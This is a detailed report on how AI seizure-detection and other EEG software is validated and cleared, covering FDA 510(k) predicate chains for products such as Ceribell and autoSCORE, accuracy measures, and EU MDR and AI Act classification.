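# Regulatory approval and multi-centre validation of AI seizure detectors and other neurological diagnostic devices

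## Seizures, EEG recordings and the software that reads them

Automated seizure detection software finds epileptic seizures in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it in intensive care units, emergency departments and epilepsy wards, where it marks possible seizures for a doctor to check. The software is a medical device, so its maker needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and hospitals need some assurance that it works on patients like theirs.

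### Seizures with and without outward signs

The International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), the field's main professional body, defines a seizure as a passing episode of signs or symptoms caused by abnormally excessive or synchronous activity among the brain's nerve cells. An electrographic seizure is one that is visible in the EEG, and it falls outside the ILAE definition if the patient has no signs or symptoms. *Neonatal Seizures*, a review of care in poorer countries, reports that seizures with no outward sign make up 40% to 60% of all seizures in critically ill newborns.

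The ILAE's latest classification, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), excludes events that show up on the EEG but have no clinical effects, and leaves newborns to a separate paper. For newborns, however, an ILAE task force defines a seizure by the EEG, so a jerking limb with no matching discharge does not count as one (Spagnoli and Pisani, *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, 2024). The task force sets no minimum duration, whereas the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (ACNS), which writes US standards for reading EEG, asks for at least 10 seconds. Software that marks an eight-second discharge in a newborn as a seizure may therefore be correct under the task force's definition but not under the ACNS's.

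Seizures can go unnoticed. In newborns, the electrical discharge causes no movement until it reaches the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives the muscles, according to *Neonatal Seizures Revisited*. Premature and very ill babies have more silent seizures than others, especially when they are given sedatives, paralysing drugs or antiseizure drugs. In adults, the main worry is nonconvulsive status epilepticus, seizure activity that persists or keeps recurring without convulsions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, describe how it can be mistaken for coma or delirium, and how a stroke, a head injury or an infection can mask it. A brain scan cannot show whether a seizure is going on.

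*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a prospective study of 236 comatose patients with no clinical sign of seizure, of whom 8% had nonconvulsive status epilepticus. Patients can also have hidden seizures after their visible ones stop. *The yield of continuous EEG monitoring in the intensive care unit* reports that at a hospital in Jeddah, 36 of 120 patients who arrived with clinical seizures also had nonconvulsive ones on the EEG. According to *An Insight into the Current Understanding of Status Epilepticus*, eleven North American hospitals monitored 550 children and found electrographic seizures in 30%, a third of whom had no outward signs. Doctors seldom order long recordings without a reason, so most of these rates describe patients already suspected of having seizures, and the rates across a whole ward would be lower.

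Staff also mistake other events for seizures. In *The Frequency of Clinical Seizures in Paroxysmal Events*, nurses and doctors in a neonatal unit noted 309 episodes that looked like seizures, and simultaneous video-EEG confirmed 63 of them, about one in five. Only one of the 128 episodes without abnormal movement was a seizure.

### More recording than readers

A routine EEG can take as little as ten minutes and often records nothing abnormal, whereas video-EEG of more than 24 hours has a high yield but needs a hospital bed and specialist staff (Chen, Ou and colleagues, *Advancements and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Electroencephalography in Epilepsy Management*, 2025). Intensive care units have moved towards continuous recording. Its use in the United States rose more than tenfold between 2004 and 2013, according to *Curriculum Innovation*, an article on training neurologists.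 The same article reports that a typical US neurology resident gets less than two months of EEG training, and that only about 60% of final-year residents feel confident reading an EEG.

*Automated Long-Term EEG Review* cites a figure of 38 minutes to read 24 hours of EEG by eye, or 44 if the recording contains seizures. At that rate, ten patients on continuous EEG would occupy a specialist for more than six hours a day. With software to guide them, the readers in that study needed 9 to 15 minutes. The researchers had set time limits, so this figure shows how quickly people can read under time pressure.

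Specialists also review continuous EEGs only at intervals. *Risk Factors for Seizures Among Young Children Monitored With Continuous Electroencephalography* describes a children's hospital in Atlanta where a neurophysiologist looked at each recording at least three times a day, and typically every two to four hours. A seizure that starts just after one review can continue unnoticed until the next. In Germany, the *IGNITE Status Epilepticus Survey* found that 49 of 71 intensive care units could get repeated routine EEGs on weekdays mainly in working hours, and 46 of 71 could not get them at weekends. Only 36% of the departments approached took part, so access across the country could be better or worse than this. In emergency departments, patients also wait for the recording itself. Luo and colleagues cite a median of 242 minutes to the first conventional EEG, while the drugs that stop status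 epilepticus work best within the first five to ten minutes of a seizure.

### From electrodes to marked events

Technicians place scalp electrodes by the international 10–20 system, which spaces them at 10% or 20% of the distance across the skull so that positions match between patients. Voltage exists only between two points, so each EEG channel records the difference either between two neighbouring electrodes (a bipolar channel) or between one electrode and the average of all of them. An amplifier measures every channel many times a second. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran an open contest for seizure detectors and gave every entrant 19 channels at 256 samples a second, or about 420 million numbers per patient per day.

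The winning program shows the usual steps. Wu, Zhao and Yener (2025), in *SeizureTransformer*, trained it on recordings from two hospital collections with sampling rates between 250 and 1,000 a second. They therefore converted everything to 256, put each channel on a common scale, and cut the signal into 60-second windows. Filtering comes next. A band-pass filter keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 120 Hz, and two notch filters take out 1 Hz and 60 Hz, where the heartbeat and the electricity supply leave traces. (European mains run at 50 Hz, so a 60 Hz notch leaves the hum of a European hospital in the signal.)

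A neural network trained on expert-marked recordings then gives each moment in the window a probability of seizure. Many other detectors give one score to a whole window. *Attention-Enhanced Dual-Branch ConvNeXt-BiLSTM Network for Subject-Independent EEG Seizure Detection* (2026) uses five-second windows that overlap by half, and *LookAroundNet* (2026) moves its window forward two seconds at a time and averages the overlapping scores. Some of the contest's entries used simpler models instead of deep networks, and fed them features calculated from the signal, such as the strength of particular frequencies or the links between channels.

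The last step turns probabilities into a list of seizure start and end times. Wu and colleagues kept only the moments that scored above 80%, deleted isolated detections, filled short gaps and discarded anything too brief to matter clinically. They acknowledge that the 80% threshold produced few false detections but relatively low sensitivity. These choices matter as much to a hospital as the network does, because a program that fills longer gaps will report one long seizure where another reports three, even if their networks produce identical scores.

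### Four kinds of tool

Some software helps specialists review long recordings. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2025), cleared one such program in October, Persyst 15 from the Californian company Persyst Development. It marks stretches of an adult's recording that may be seizures, using either the full 10–20 set of electrodes or only ten, though it is somewhat less sensitive with ten. A separate component for newborns can work with as few as three. Persyst 15 can also send notifications during a recording, but these may arrive several minutes after a seizure begins.

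Point-of-care EEG lets bedside staff make the recording. Ceribell, another Californian company, makes a headband with 10 electrodes that takes about five minutes to apply. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of Ceribell's detection software in April for patients aged one and over. The software alerts staff when seizure burden, the share of a stretch of recording taken up by seizure activity, reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. Fewer electrodes cover less of the brain, and Luo and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of about 75% for detecting seizures with 8 to 10 electrodes. They regard rapid EEG as a screening tool to be followed by a full recording.

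Some EEG software looks for spikes and other abnormalities instead of seizures. A spike, or interictal epileptiform discharge, is a brief abnormal wave that occurs between seizures and supports a diagnosis of epilepsy. autoSCORE 2.0, by the Norwegian company Holberg EEG, marks spikes and other abnormalities, sorts them into four types and attaches a probability to each. The summary that accompanied its clearance by the FDA (2025) includes the sentence "autoSCORE cannot detect or classify seizures", so hospitals cannot use it as a seizure alarm.

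Some wearables detect seizures without EEG. EpiWatch, an Apple Watch app that the FDA (2025) cleared in March, uses the watch's sensors to recognise tonic-clonic seizures, in which the whole body stiffens and then jerks. It does not detect the silent seizures seen in intensive care. The app is for people aged five and over during periods of rest, and it alerts a caregiver by phone call, text message and email.

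Some products fall into more than one category; Persyst 15, for example, detects both spikes and seizures. The difference between marking a possible seizure and diagnosing a condition is more important. Ceribell's ordinary detection software gives no diagnostic conclusion, but the company's Status Epilepticus Monitor has an FDA indication for diagnosing electrographic status epilepticus in adults. One component of Persyst 15 has a similar indication.

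### Measures of accuracy

Testers score a detector against a reference standard, usually the judgement of expert readers. Suppose the experts find 10 seizures in a 24-hour recording. The software marks 20 events, of which 8 match seizures and 12 do not, so it misses 2 seizures. To calculate specificity and negative predictive value, suppose also that each seizure and false detection fills exactly one of the day's 1,440 minutes.

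| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (positive percent agreement) | Share of reference seizures that the software finds | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of the software's detections that are correct | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) | About 53% |
| False positive rate | Wrong detections per day or per hour | 12 a day, or 0.5 an hour |
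| Specificity | Share of seizure-free time that the software leaves unmarked | 1,418 of 1,430 minutes, or 99.2% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unmarked time that is free of seizures | 1,418 of 1,420 minutes, or 99.9% |

The figures in the last two rows are very high, even though three in five of the detector's detections are false. Seizures take up so little of a day that almost any program gets most of the day right. One that never marked anything would be correct for 99.3% of the minutes, slightly more than the detector in the example. Counting by event avoids this problem because there is no way to count "non-seizures". Dan and colleagues therefore count only hits, false detections and misses, and report no specificity. All the event figures depend on what counts as a match, which testers have to define in advance.

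In Ceribell's FDA file, the false positive rate at the 10% alert level is 0.18 an hour, or about four a day for each patient.

Specificity becomes useful when the question is whether a patient is having seizures at all. Luo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies of software for nonconvulsive seizures, with a pooled sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 83%. If 8 of 100 patients were having seizures, the rate among the comatose patients above, the software would flag nearly all 8, along with about 16 of the other 92, so roughly one flag in three would be right. If 40 of the 100 were having seizures, nearly four in five flags would be right. Precision depends on how common seizures are among the patients tested as well as on the software, so a figure from a specialist centre will not hold in a general one.

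### Who decides

The developer first chooses the training recordings, the threshold and the patients for whom it will claim the device works. A regulator then rules on that claim. In the United States, most of this software goes through clearance, the FDA's finding that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (its predicate). In the European Union, an independent notified body assesses devices for the CE mark. Neither clearance nor a CE mark obliges doctors to use the product.

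Professional bodies define seizures and recommend who should have an EEG. Ceribell's software takes its three alert levels from the ACNS categories "frequent", "abundant" and "continuous". International guidelines recommend urgent EEG monitoring for patients whose consciousness stays altered after a convulsive seizure, which creates demand for recordings but does not favour any method of reading them.

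Payers decide whether hospitals are reimbursed for using seizure-detection software. After the FDA cleared Ceribell's ClarityPro software for diagnosing status epilepticus, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, granted an add-on payment of up to $913.90 per eligible case, according to 24x7's *Ceribell ClarityPro receives FDA clearance*. Such add-on payments are temporary.

The hospital has to choose the alert level, name the person who answers at night, and make sure that a qualified reader checks the EEG afterwards. Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath (2026), in *Rewiring the brain*, consider EEG software close to ready for clinical use as decision support under a neurologist's supervision. The hospital must also weigh whether continuous monitoring improves patient outcomes, which accuracy figures do not measure. Continuous EEG finds more seizures than routine EEG but takes a great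 deal of staff time, and *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* describes its effect on outcomes as still debated.

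## How the US Food and Drug Administration clears seizure detection software

The FDA regulates only some health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and seizure detection software is among them. What its maker must prove depends on how risky the FDA considers that type of device and whether a similar product is already on sale.

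### Risk classes and routes to market

Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages. Their makers must register with the FDA, list the product, follow good manufacturing practice and label it truthfully. These general controls apply to every device. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, including NeuroPace's RNS System, an implant that detects abnormal activity inside the skull and responds with electrical pulses.

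A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate, and has the same intended use. If the two differ technically, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. De Novo classification is for low-risk or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA assesses the device itself and writes a regulation for its type, and other makers can then use the device as their predicate.

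When the FDA clears a device, it judges how the device compares with another, rather than judging the device on its own as it does for approval. A company that implies a cleared device has official approval breaks the rules on misbranding. The FDA referred Ceribell to that rule in its clearance letter of June 2026, and added that finding a device equivalent to another does not mean it meets the law's other requirements.

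Nearly all medical AI takes the 510(k) route. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k)s and two through De Novos (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026).

### The first seizure monitor without EEG

Wearable seizure monitors needed a De Novo request because no similar device was on the market. The Brain Sentinel Monitoring and Alerting System senses the electrical activity of an upper-arm muscle instead of the brain. The FDA granted its request, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces as *De Novo Classification Request for Brain Sentinel® Monitoring and Alerting System*, in February 2017 after a review of 829 days. In October 2017, the agency published *Classification of the Non-Electroencephalogram Physiological Signal Based Seizure Monitoring System*, the order that placed all such monitors in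 class II.

The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 882.1580, appears in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, as *Non-electroencephalogram (EEG) physiological signal based seizure monitoring system*. It covers noninvasive prescription devices that use signals other than EEG. Under its special controls, makers must describe the software in detail, including any proprietary algorithm, show that the parts touching the skin are biocompatible, test electrical, thermal and mechanical safety, and train users. They must also test the monitor clinically in the intended patients and setting, measuring positive percent agreement and the false alarm rate. The labelling must summarise those results and explain how to set the detection threshold.

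The regulation sets no minimum for either measure, so the FDA has to judge case by case whether a monitor is accurate enough. Under the product code definition in the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database, these monitors are not meant to predict seizures or to serve as standalone seizure monitors.

### A 510(k) for EEG software, step by step

EEG machines were on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress brought medical devices under the present system, so EEG software has always had a predicate, an earlier device it can be compared with. The file on Ceribell's April 2025 clearance, which the FDA publishes as K241589, is a good guide to the process. Its full text is also in Innolitics' *Ceribell Seizure Detection Software*.

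The maker of seizure detection software first identifies how the FDA classifies it. The FDA regulates this software as a class II device under 21 CFR 882.1400, which covers electroencephalographs. The regulation describes an electroencephalograph as a device that measures and records the brain's electrical activity through two or more electrodes on the head, although the detection software does no recording itself. The FDA uses three-letter codes to separate types of product. Software that marks seizures or spikes has the code OMB, "automatic event detection software for full-montage electroencephalograph". A full montage is the complete set of scalp electrodes, but the code also covers Ceribell's ten-electrode system.

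The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database defines code OMB as software that marks spikes, seizures and seizure-like events to help people find them and review long recordings. The definition ends with "All output subject to verification by qualified user", so a person has to confirm what the software marks. It does not specify who counts as qualified. For autoSCORE, Holberg's spike detector, the user must be qualified to review EEGs clinically. Ceribell's file uses the looser term "qualified clinical practitioners".

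The maker then chooses one or more predicates, which can include one of its own earlier products. Ceribell named its 2019 device, which already contained a seizure detector for adults.

A table then compares the two products. Ceribell's has rows for intended use, indications for use, patient population and place of use, and the company gives its own assessment in each. Intended use is the general purpose of a device, and the indications for use add the patients, conditions and users. Ceribell wanted to lower the minimum age from 18 to 1. It argued that this changed the indications but not the intended use, and that its clinical data showed the change raised no new questions of safety. At least in Innolitics' copy of the table, one row wrongly gives the predicate's minimum age as 8, while another gives 18, which matches the 2019 file.

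The fourth part is engineering evidence. Ceribell tested its software in line with the FDA's guidance on software documentation, and tested usability under the international standard IEC 62366-1. Holberg reported code reviews and unit, integration and system tests. Neither company had to test electrical safety, because neither product includes hardware.

A 510(k) submission does not always require clinical data, but submissions for this type of device do. The FDA (2025) file on autoSCORE 2.0 gives two reasons: the predicate devices had themselves relied on clinical studies, and it is not well understood how laboratory tests of such software relate to clinical results. Ceribell ran its software on stored recordings from 1,701 patients and compared the output with the majority view of three neurologists who had not seen that output. To pass, the software had to meet criteria set in advance: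 a 95% confidence interval above 70% for sensitivity and below 0.446 an hour for false positives.

If the FDA clears the software, it finally posts its letter, a one-page form with the indications for use, and a summary of the submission. The company, which has the most to gain, writes the summary, and this is the main public account of the evidence. Ceribell's summary mentions a predetermined change control plan, which allows some later updates to the algorithm without a new 510(k).

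Review times vary a good deal. The FDA received this file on 3 June 2024 and cleared it 310 days later. The version for infants took 143 days, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The general controls continue to apply after clearance. In its 2026 letter to Ceribell, the FDA cites a new quality regulation that builds on the international standard ISO 13485, whereas its 2025 letters cite the older American rules.

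### Two chains of predicates

Each cleared device can become the predicate for a later one, so clearances can form chains. The first two digits of a file number give the year of submission.

| File and date of clearance | Product | Predicates | What the product does, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| K191301, September 2019 | Ceribell Pocket EEG Device | Ceribell's 2017 recorder; Persyst 13 | Detects seizures in adults |
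| K241589, April 2025 | Ceribell Seizure Detection Software | K191301 | Detects seizures from age one |
| K252070, November 2025 | Ceribell Infant Seizure Detection Software | K241589 | Detects seizures in newborns and infants under one |
| K171720, April 2018 | encevis, from the Austrian Institute of Technology | Persyst 12; Persyst 13 | Detects seizures and spikes in adults |
| K231068, January 2024 | autoSCORE | encevis; Persyst 13 | Marks spikes and other abnormalities from three months |
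| K243743, April 2025 | autoSCORE 2.0 | encevis; autoSCORE 1.4 | The same, now including recordings longer than four hours from age two |
| K260998, June 2026 | Ceribell Neurology Review Software | encevis 2.1; autoSCORE 2.0 | Reduces artefacts, and marks epileptiform abnormalities from age one |

In May 2017 the FDA cleared Ceribell's EEG recorder, described in Innolitics' *Ceribell Pocket EEG Device*. Its indications ruled out automated alerts. When the company added a seizure detector two years later, no single predicate covered the combination. According to Innolitics, Ceribell therefore named its own recorder as the predicate for the hardware and Persyst 13 as the predicate for the seizure detection. Persyst 13 required the full 10–20 set of electrodes and marked a seizure after 11 seconds of continuous activity. Ceribell used ten electrodes and gave its first alert after 30 seconds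 of seizure activity within a five-minute window. The company argued that the difference between these alerts had no clinical relevance, and ran both programs on the same 60 patients.

Ceribell started with adults in intensive care and epilepsy units, and its 2025 clearances changed which patients the software covered more than what it did. In April the company removed the hardware from the submission, updated the algorithm and added children. In November the FDA cleared a version for infants, including premature babies as young as 25 weeks, counted from the mother's last menstrual period. The predicate was the April product, which Ceribell had not tested on anyone under one year old.

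The other chain narrows the task instead. Innolitics' *encevis* describes the 2018 product as a suite that detects seizures and spikes, reduces artefacts and calculates several measures of brain activity. Holberg compared autoSCORE only with the suite's spike detection. Because encevis was for adults, Holberg also used Persyst 13, which could mark spikes in patients as young as one month, as a predicate for children. Neither predicate sorted abnormalities into types as autoSCORE does, so Holberg supported that function with a comparison against human experts (FDA, 2024). The second version of autoSCORE kept the same AI model but includes home recordings, which the first version excluded.

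Both chains lead back to Persyst 13, and Ceribell's Neurology Review Software joined them again in June 2026. Ceribell named encevis 2.1, which the FDA had cleared in September 2024, as the predicate for artefact reduction, and autoSCORE 2.0 as the predicate for marking abnormalities. Ceribell does not claim that the software detects seizures. Somewhat oddly, it compared the software's artefact reduction with Persyst's, which was not a named predicate. The FDA cleared the software in 90 days.

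### What the indications for use leave out

The indications for Ceribell's detectors are close to those of encevis and Persyst 13, and their wording limits what the maker has to prove. The software marks "previously acquired" sections of EEG, meaning sections already recorded, even if only a few minutes earlier. The indications list delays of up to several minutes, so the company need not show that an alert comes soon enough to change treatment. The marked sections "may correspond" to seizures and are meant to assist a practitioner, so a false mark is more a waste of the practitioner's time than a clinical error. Because the software gives no diagnostic conclusion, its maker does not have to show that it can diagnose patients correctly. The software also does not replace real-time monitoring by a trained expert, who in theory can still catch a seizure it misses.

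In the autoSCORE 2.0 file, Holberg considers major harm to patients unlikely and expects an error to cause a minor injury at most, because the software provides no diagnosis and professionals review the results. The 2024 indications also exclude seizure detection, so Holberg did not have to test that function, although both predicates had it. The company argued that the missing features lowered the risk because the software produces fewer outputs.

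The argument holds only if a competent reader checks the EEG. Hospitals buy rapid EEG largely because they have no such reader overnight, and specialists review even continuous recordings only at intervals. In the meantime, a nurse or intensive care doctor has to decide how to respond to an alert. An alert that no one can check has nearly the same effect as a diagnosis, whatever the label calls it, and the absence of an alert can falsely reassure staff.

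Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Monitor shows that the FDA can clear a device through the 510(k) route even when its indications go beyond its predicate's. The monitor is indicated for diagnosis, while the indications of its predicate, the 2019 device, disclaim any diagnosis. It still has the same product code as the other detectors. According to Innolitics' *Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor*, the company argued that both products detect seizures in much the same way and that the new one only adds a calculation. Following the ACNS definition, the monitor reports status epilepticus when a seizure lasts ten minutes or when seizures fill a fifth of any hour.

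The stronger claim required more from Ceribell, which tested the monitor on all the eligible recordings that six hospitals had made in a year and added an analysis of benefits and risks. The monitor's main benefit was speed, since a neurologist's reading can take 12 to 24 hours and the monitor lets the bedside team start drugs before then. But there were only ten cases of status epilepticus among the 350 patients. The monitor found all ten, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72%. Ceribell argued that patients whose cases were missed would be no worse off than without the device, because doctors would otherwise be deciding without an EEG. That is true only if a negative result doesn't make staff less inclined to treat or to call a neurologist, and the study could not test this because it used stored recordings.

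The indications also fit poorly with the code's requirement that a qualified user verify all output. Under the indications, clinicians are to review the EEG for patterns other than status epilepticus and weigh the monitor's diagnosis with other clinical information. If they start treatment based on the output, a specialist verifies it afterwards.

### Equivalence as a test for AI

Comparison with an existing product suits this kind of software because recordings differ greatly in difficulty. Two programs' published percentages often can't be compared, but testing both on the same patients is fair to each. Ceribell ran such a test in 2019, and the makers of encevis and autoSCORE have also done so. According to Innolitics' summary of the file, encevis found about 75% of seizures, the same as Persyst 12, but made seven false detections a day against Persyst's 10.6. The route is also quick enough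 for improved versions to reach hospitals before they are out of date. Brain Sentinel's review took well over twice as long as the slowest of the Ceribell reviews above.

The evidence has also grown, although the legal standard has not changed. Ceribell's first detector was tested on 60 patients from two hospitals, and the 2025 version on more than 1,680 patients. A company that needed a new full approval for each version might not have extended its detector beyond adults.

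A weakness of this process is that a new device needs only to match its predicate, which may be poor. In the same encevis file, Persyst 12 found 8.7% of the spikes that experts had marked, so a program could miss most spikes and still outperform it. Seven years later, Holberg used encevis as the comparator and ran it on 80 long recordings. Encevis placed at least one spike marker in every recording, including the 31 in which experts found no spikes, so its specificity was zero. The scoring rule was harsh, since a single stray marker in hours of EEG counted as a positive result. Even so, beating a specificity of zero proves little, and the study's comparison with human experts is more informative.

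Chains of predicates create a second difficulty, because a series of small steps can add up to a large one. Newborns' seizures look different from adults' and have their own definitions, yet Ceribell never had to compare a detector for premature babies with one for adults and consider whether the two tasks were alike. Ceribell addressed that question in its infant file with test data on 713 babies. This is reasonable, but it makes the predicate almost irrelevant to judging whether the software works.

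Performance thresholds can also carry over from one file to the next. The limit of 0.446 false positives an hour, or nearly 11 a day, appears in Ceribell's 2019 file with no explanation of where it came from. At that time the detector also had to come within 10% of Persyst 13 on the same recordings. The later files keep the limit but drop the comparison, and in 2026 Ceribell used the same figure for epileptiform abnormalities, a different kind of event. The company also changed how it applied the limit. In April 2025 every age group had to pass separately. In Innolitics' *Ceribell Infant Seizure Detection Software*, the babies as a whole passed, but the upper confidence limit for the most premature group was 0.458 false positives an hour, slightly above 0.446.

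Technical comparison is least useful for neural networks. Holberg's table lists the algorithms of both encevis and autoSCORE as convolutional neural networks, a common type of image and signal analyser, and gives the verdict "identical". But two such networks can differ in their training data, size and thresholds, and can behave quite differently on the same patient. Shared design is therefore almost no evidence that two trained networks perform alike, though it is some evidence for catheters or batteries.

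These objections apply more to the comparison with a predicate than to clearance as the FDA practises it. In recent files, the main evidence is a test of the algorithm against expert readers, on patients whose data were not used to train it, and this evidence would be useful even without a predicate. However, there is no public standard for how accurate a detector has to be. The maker proposes the pass marks and the FDA accepts or rejects them, so two cleared products may have passed quite different tests.

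### The draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA proposed more uniform requirements for what makers should submit, in a 67-page draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the guidance covers the user interface, risks and data systems over a product's whole life, and gives examples of the documentation the agency would like to see. Such guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and does not bind companies, even when final.

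The FDA had received 48 comments on its draft AI guidance when the comment period closed in April 2025, according to *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, a commentary by the insurer Medmarc. The two main trade associations for device makers wanted the draft to fit better with the FDA's other guidance on AI. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that industry also objected to a single approach for all devices, arguing that the draft concentrates on complex AI and neglects simpler systems. EEG software spans that range, from deep networks to programs that apply fixed rules to a few features of the signal.

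The Federal Register notice described the draft guidance as neither final nor ready to implement, and that still appears to be the case in early December 2026. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if resources allow. Medmarc took the agenda for fiscal year 2026 to mean that the final version might not appear until late in the calendar year. Until then, companies preparing a 510(k) for seizure detection software can work from the general 2023 guidance on device software, which Ceribell cites in its files, and from the summaries of products already cleared.

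## Approval in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A seizure detector on sale in the European Union must carry the CE mark, by which its maker declares that the product meets EU law. No public agency grants the mark. The governing law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Makers of the lowest-risk devices declare conformity on their own. All other devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

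### What a notified body examines

The MDR sorts devices into four classes of rising risk, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under the usual procedure for the upper three, the notified body audits the company's quality management system, meaning the way it designs, tests, releases and corrects its products. The notified body also reads the technical documentation, which contains the device's intended purpose, risk analysis, software tests and clinical evaluation.

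The notified body assesses the technical file of every class III device. For class IIb it assesses the file of at least one representative device from each generic group, and for class IIa at least one from each broader category. A company with several class IIa EEG products could therefore sell one of them for some time before anyone outside the company reviewed its file. A start-up with a single product would have that product's file assessed before it went on sale.

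### How Rule 11 classes EEG software

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets the class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. If more than one part of the rule applies, the software is placed in the highest applicable class.

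The European Commission publishes official guidance on the rule, known as MDCG 2019-11. The guidance reserves the higher classes for cases where a decision based on wrong output is reasonably likely to cause the harm, and it counts "cerebral functions" among the vital parameters. A table in it, adapted from the work of an international forum of regulators, is meant as an aid and does not bind anyone:

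| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the decision | Software informs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The first example is a bedside alert that warns intensive care staff when seizure burden crosses a threshold. It monitors brain activity, and status epilepticus is an immediate danger, so the monitoring part of the rule puts it in class IIb. The table also puts it in class IIb, because the patient is critically ill and the alert drives what the nurse or doctor does next. If the maker claims that the software diagnoses status epilepticus, as Ceribell does in the United States, the table points to class III.

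A strict notified body could reach class III even without that claim. If the detector misses a seizure, the patient may keep seizing for hours, which can cause permanent brain injury. The maker would reply that a specialist reads the EEG afterwards, but that argument is weak where no specialist is on duty at night. The guidance also puts image software that guides acute stroke treatment in class III, and status epilepticus is similarly urgent. Class IIb still seems the most natural class for an alert that only assists, but this is a judgement on which notified bodies might differ.

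A spike finder such as autoSCORE works on a finished recording, so the monitoring part of Rule 11 does not apply. It falls in class IIa because it only informs the diagnosis, and the neurologist usually has the patient's history and the whole EEG to hand. However, a false spike can contribute to a patient taking antiseizure drugs for years and losing their driving licence, and a notified body that considered this a serious deterioration in health would choose class IIb. A spike finder sold for planning epilepsy surgery would also be class IIb, because Rule 11 explicitly names surgical intervention.

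Both products are in the same class in the United States, but in Europe the maker's wording of the intended purpose can move the same program up or down a class. The maker also makes the first assessment, as the Finnish medicines agency Fimea points out, and the notified body then checks it. Guidance can't change the rule, which is law. The current guidance dates from October 2019, and the European Commission announced a revised edition in June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*).

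### Clinical evaluation in place of a predicate

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, whatever its class. The maker starts with a plan that names the patients, the expected benefit, the outcomes that would demonstrate it, and the balance of benefit and risk that would be acceptable given current medical practice. The maker then collects the published literature and its own data, favourable or not, judges their quality, and runs new studies where there are gaps. The notified body reviews the resulting report.

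EU guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts. The maker of a seizure detector must show that the EEG patterns the program looks for indicate seizures, which nobody disputes. It must also show that the program processes the signal reliably, and that it finds seizures in the intended patients when the intended staff use it. The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false positive rate. The maker proposes acceptable levels and justifies them, much as in a US clearance.

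In a 510(k), equivalence to the predicate is the legal finding, whereas under the MDR it allows a maker to use another device's clinical data. The maker must still show that its own device is safe and that the benefits outweigh the risks. To count as equivalent under the MDR, the two devices must be alike technically, including in their software algorithms, and must serve similar patients, "including as regards age". There must be no clinically significant difference between them in safety or performance. The maker also needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which a competitor has little reason to give.

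In Europe, Ceribell could hardly have relied on data from its older product to support its infant detector, because it had never tested the older product on babies. The main evidence would have had to come from the company's infant study, as in practice it did in the United States.

For class III devices, the MDR normally requires a clinical investigation, a study on human subjects under the regulation's own rules. Ceribell's US submissions relied on stored recordings, which would probably not be enough. A company that wants to claim in Europe that its device diagnoses status epilepticus may therefore have to run a prospective study that the FDA did not ask for.

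### What the AI Act adds

Both the MDR and the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) apply to AI medical devices. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. Rule 11 of the MDR puts almost all diagnostic software in class IIa or above, which requires assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing therefore concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are automatically high-risk, and that the only exceptions are some self-certified ones.

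"High-risk" is a single legal category here, so a spike detector in class IIa and a stroke tool in class III get the same label and duties.

Some of those duties have no close match in the MDR. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and suited to the setting of use. A company that trained a detector in epilepsy units and sold it to intensive care units would have to address that mismatch in its file, even if the accuracy figures looked good. The system must also keep automatic logs, which would let the hospital and the maker reconstruct what the software had marked, and when, after a missed seizure.

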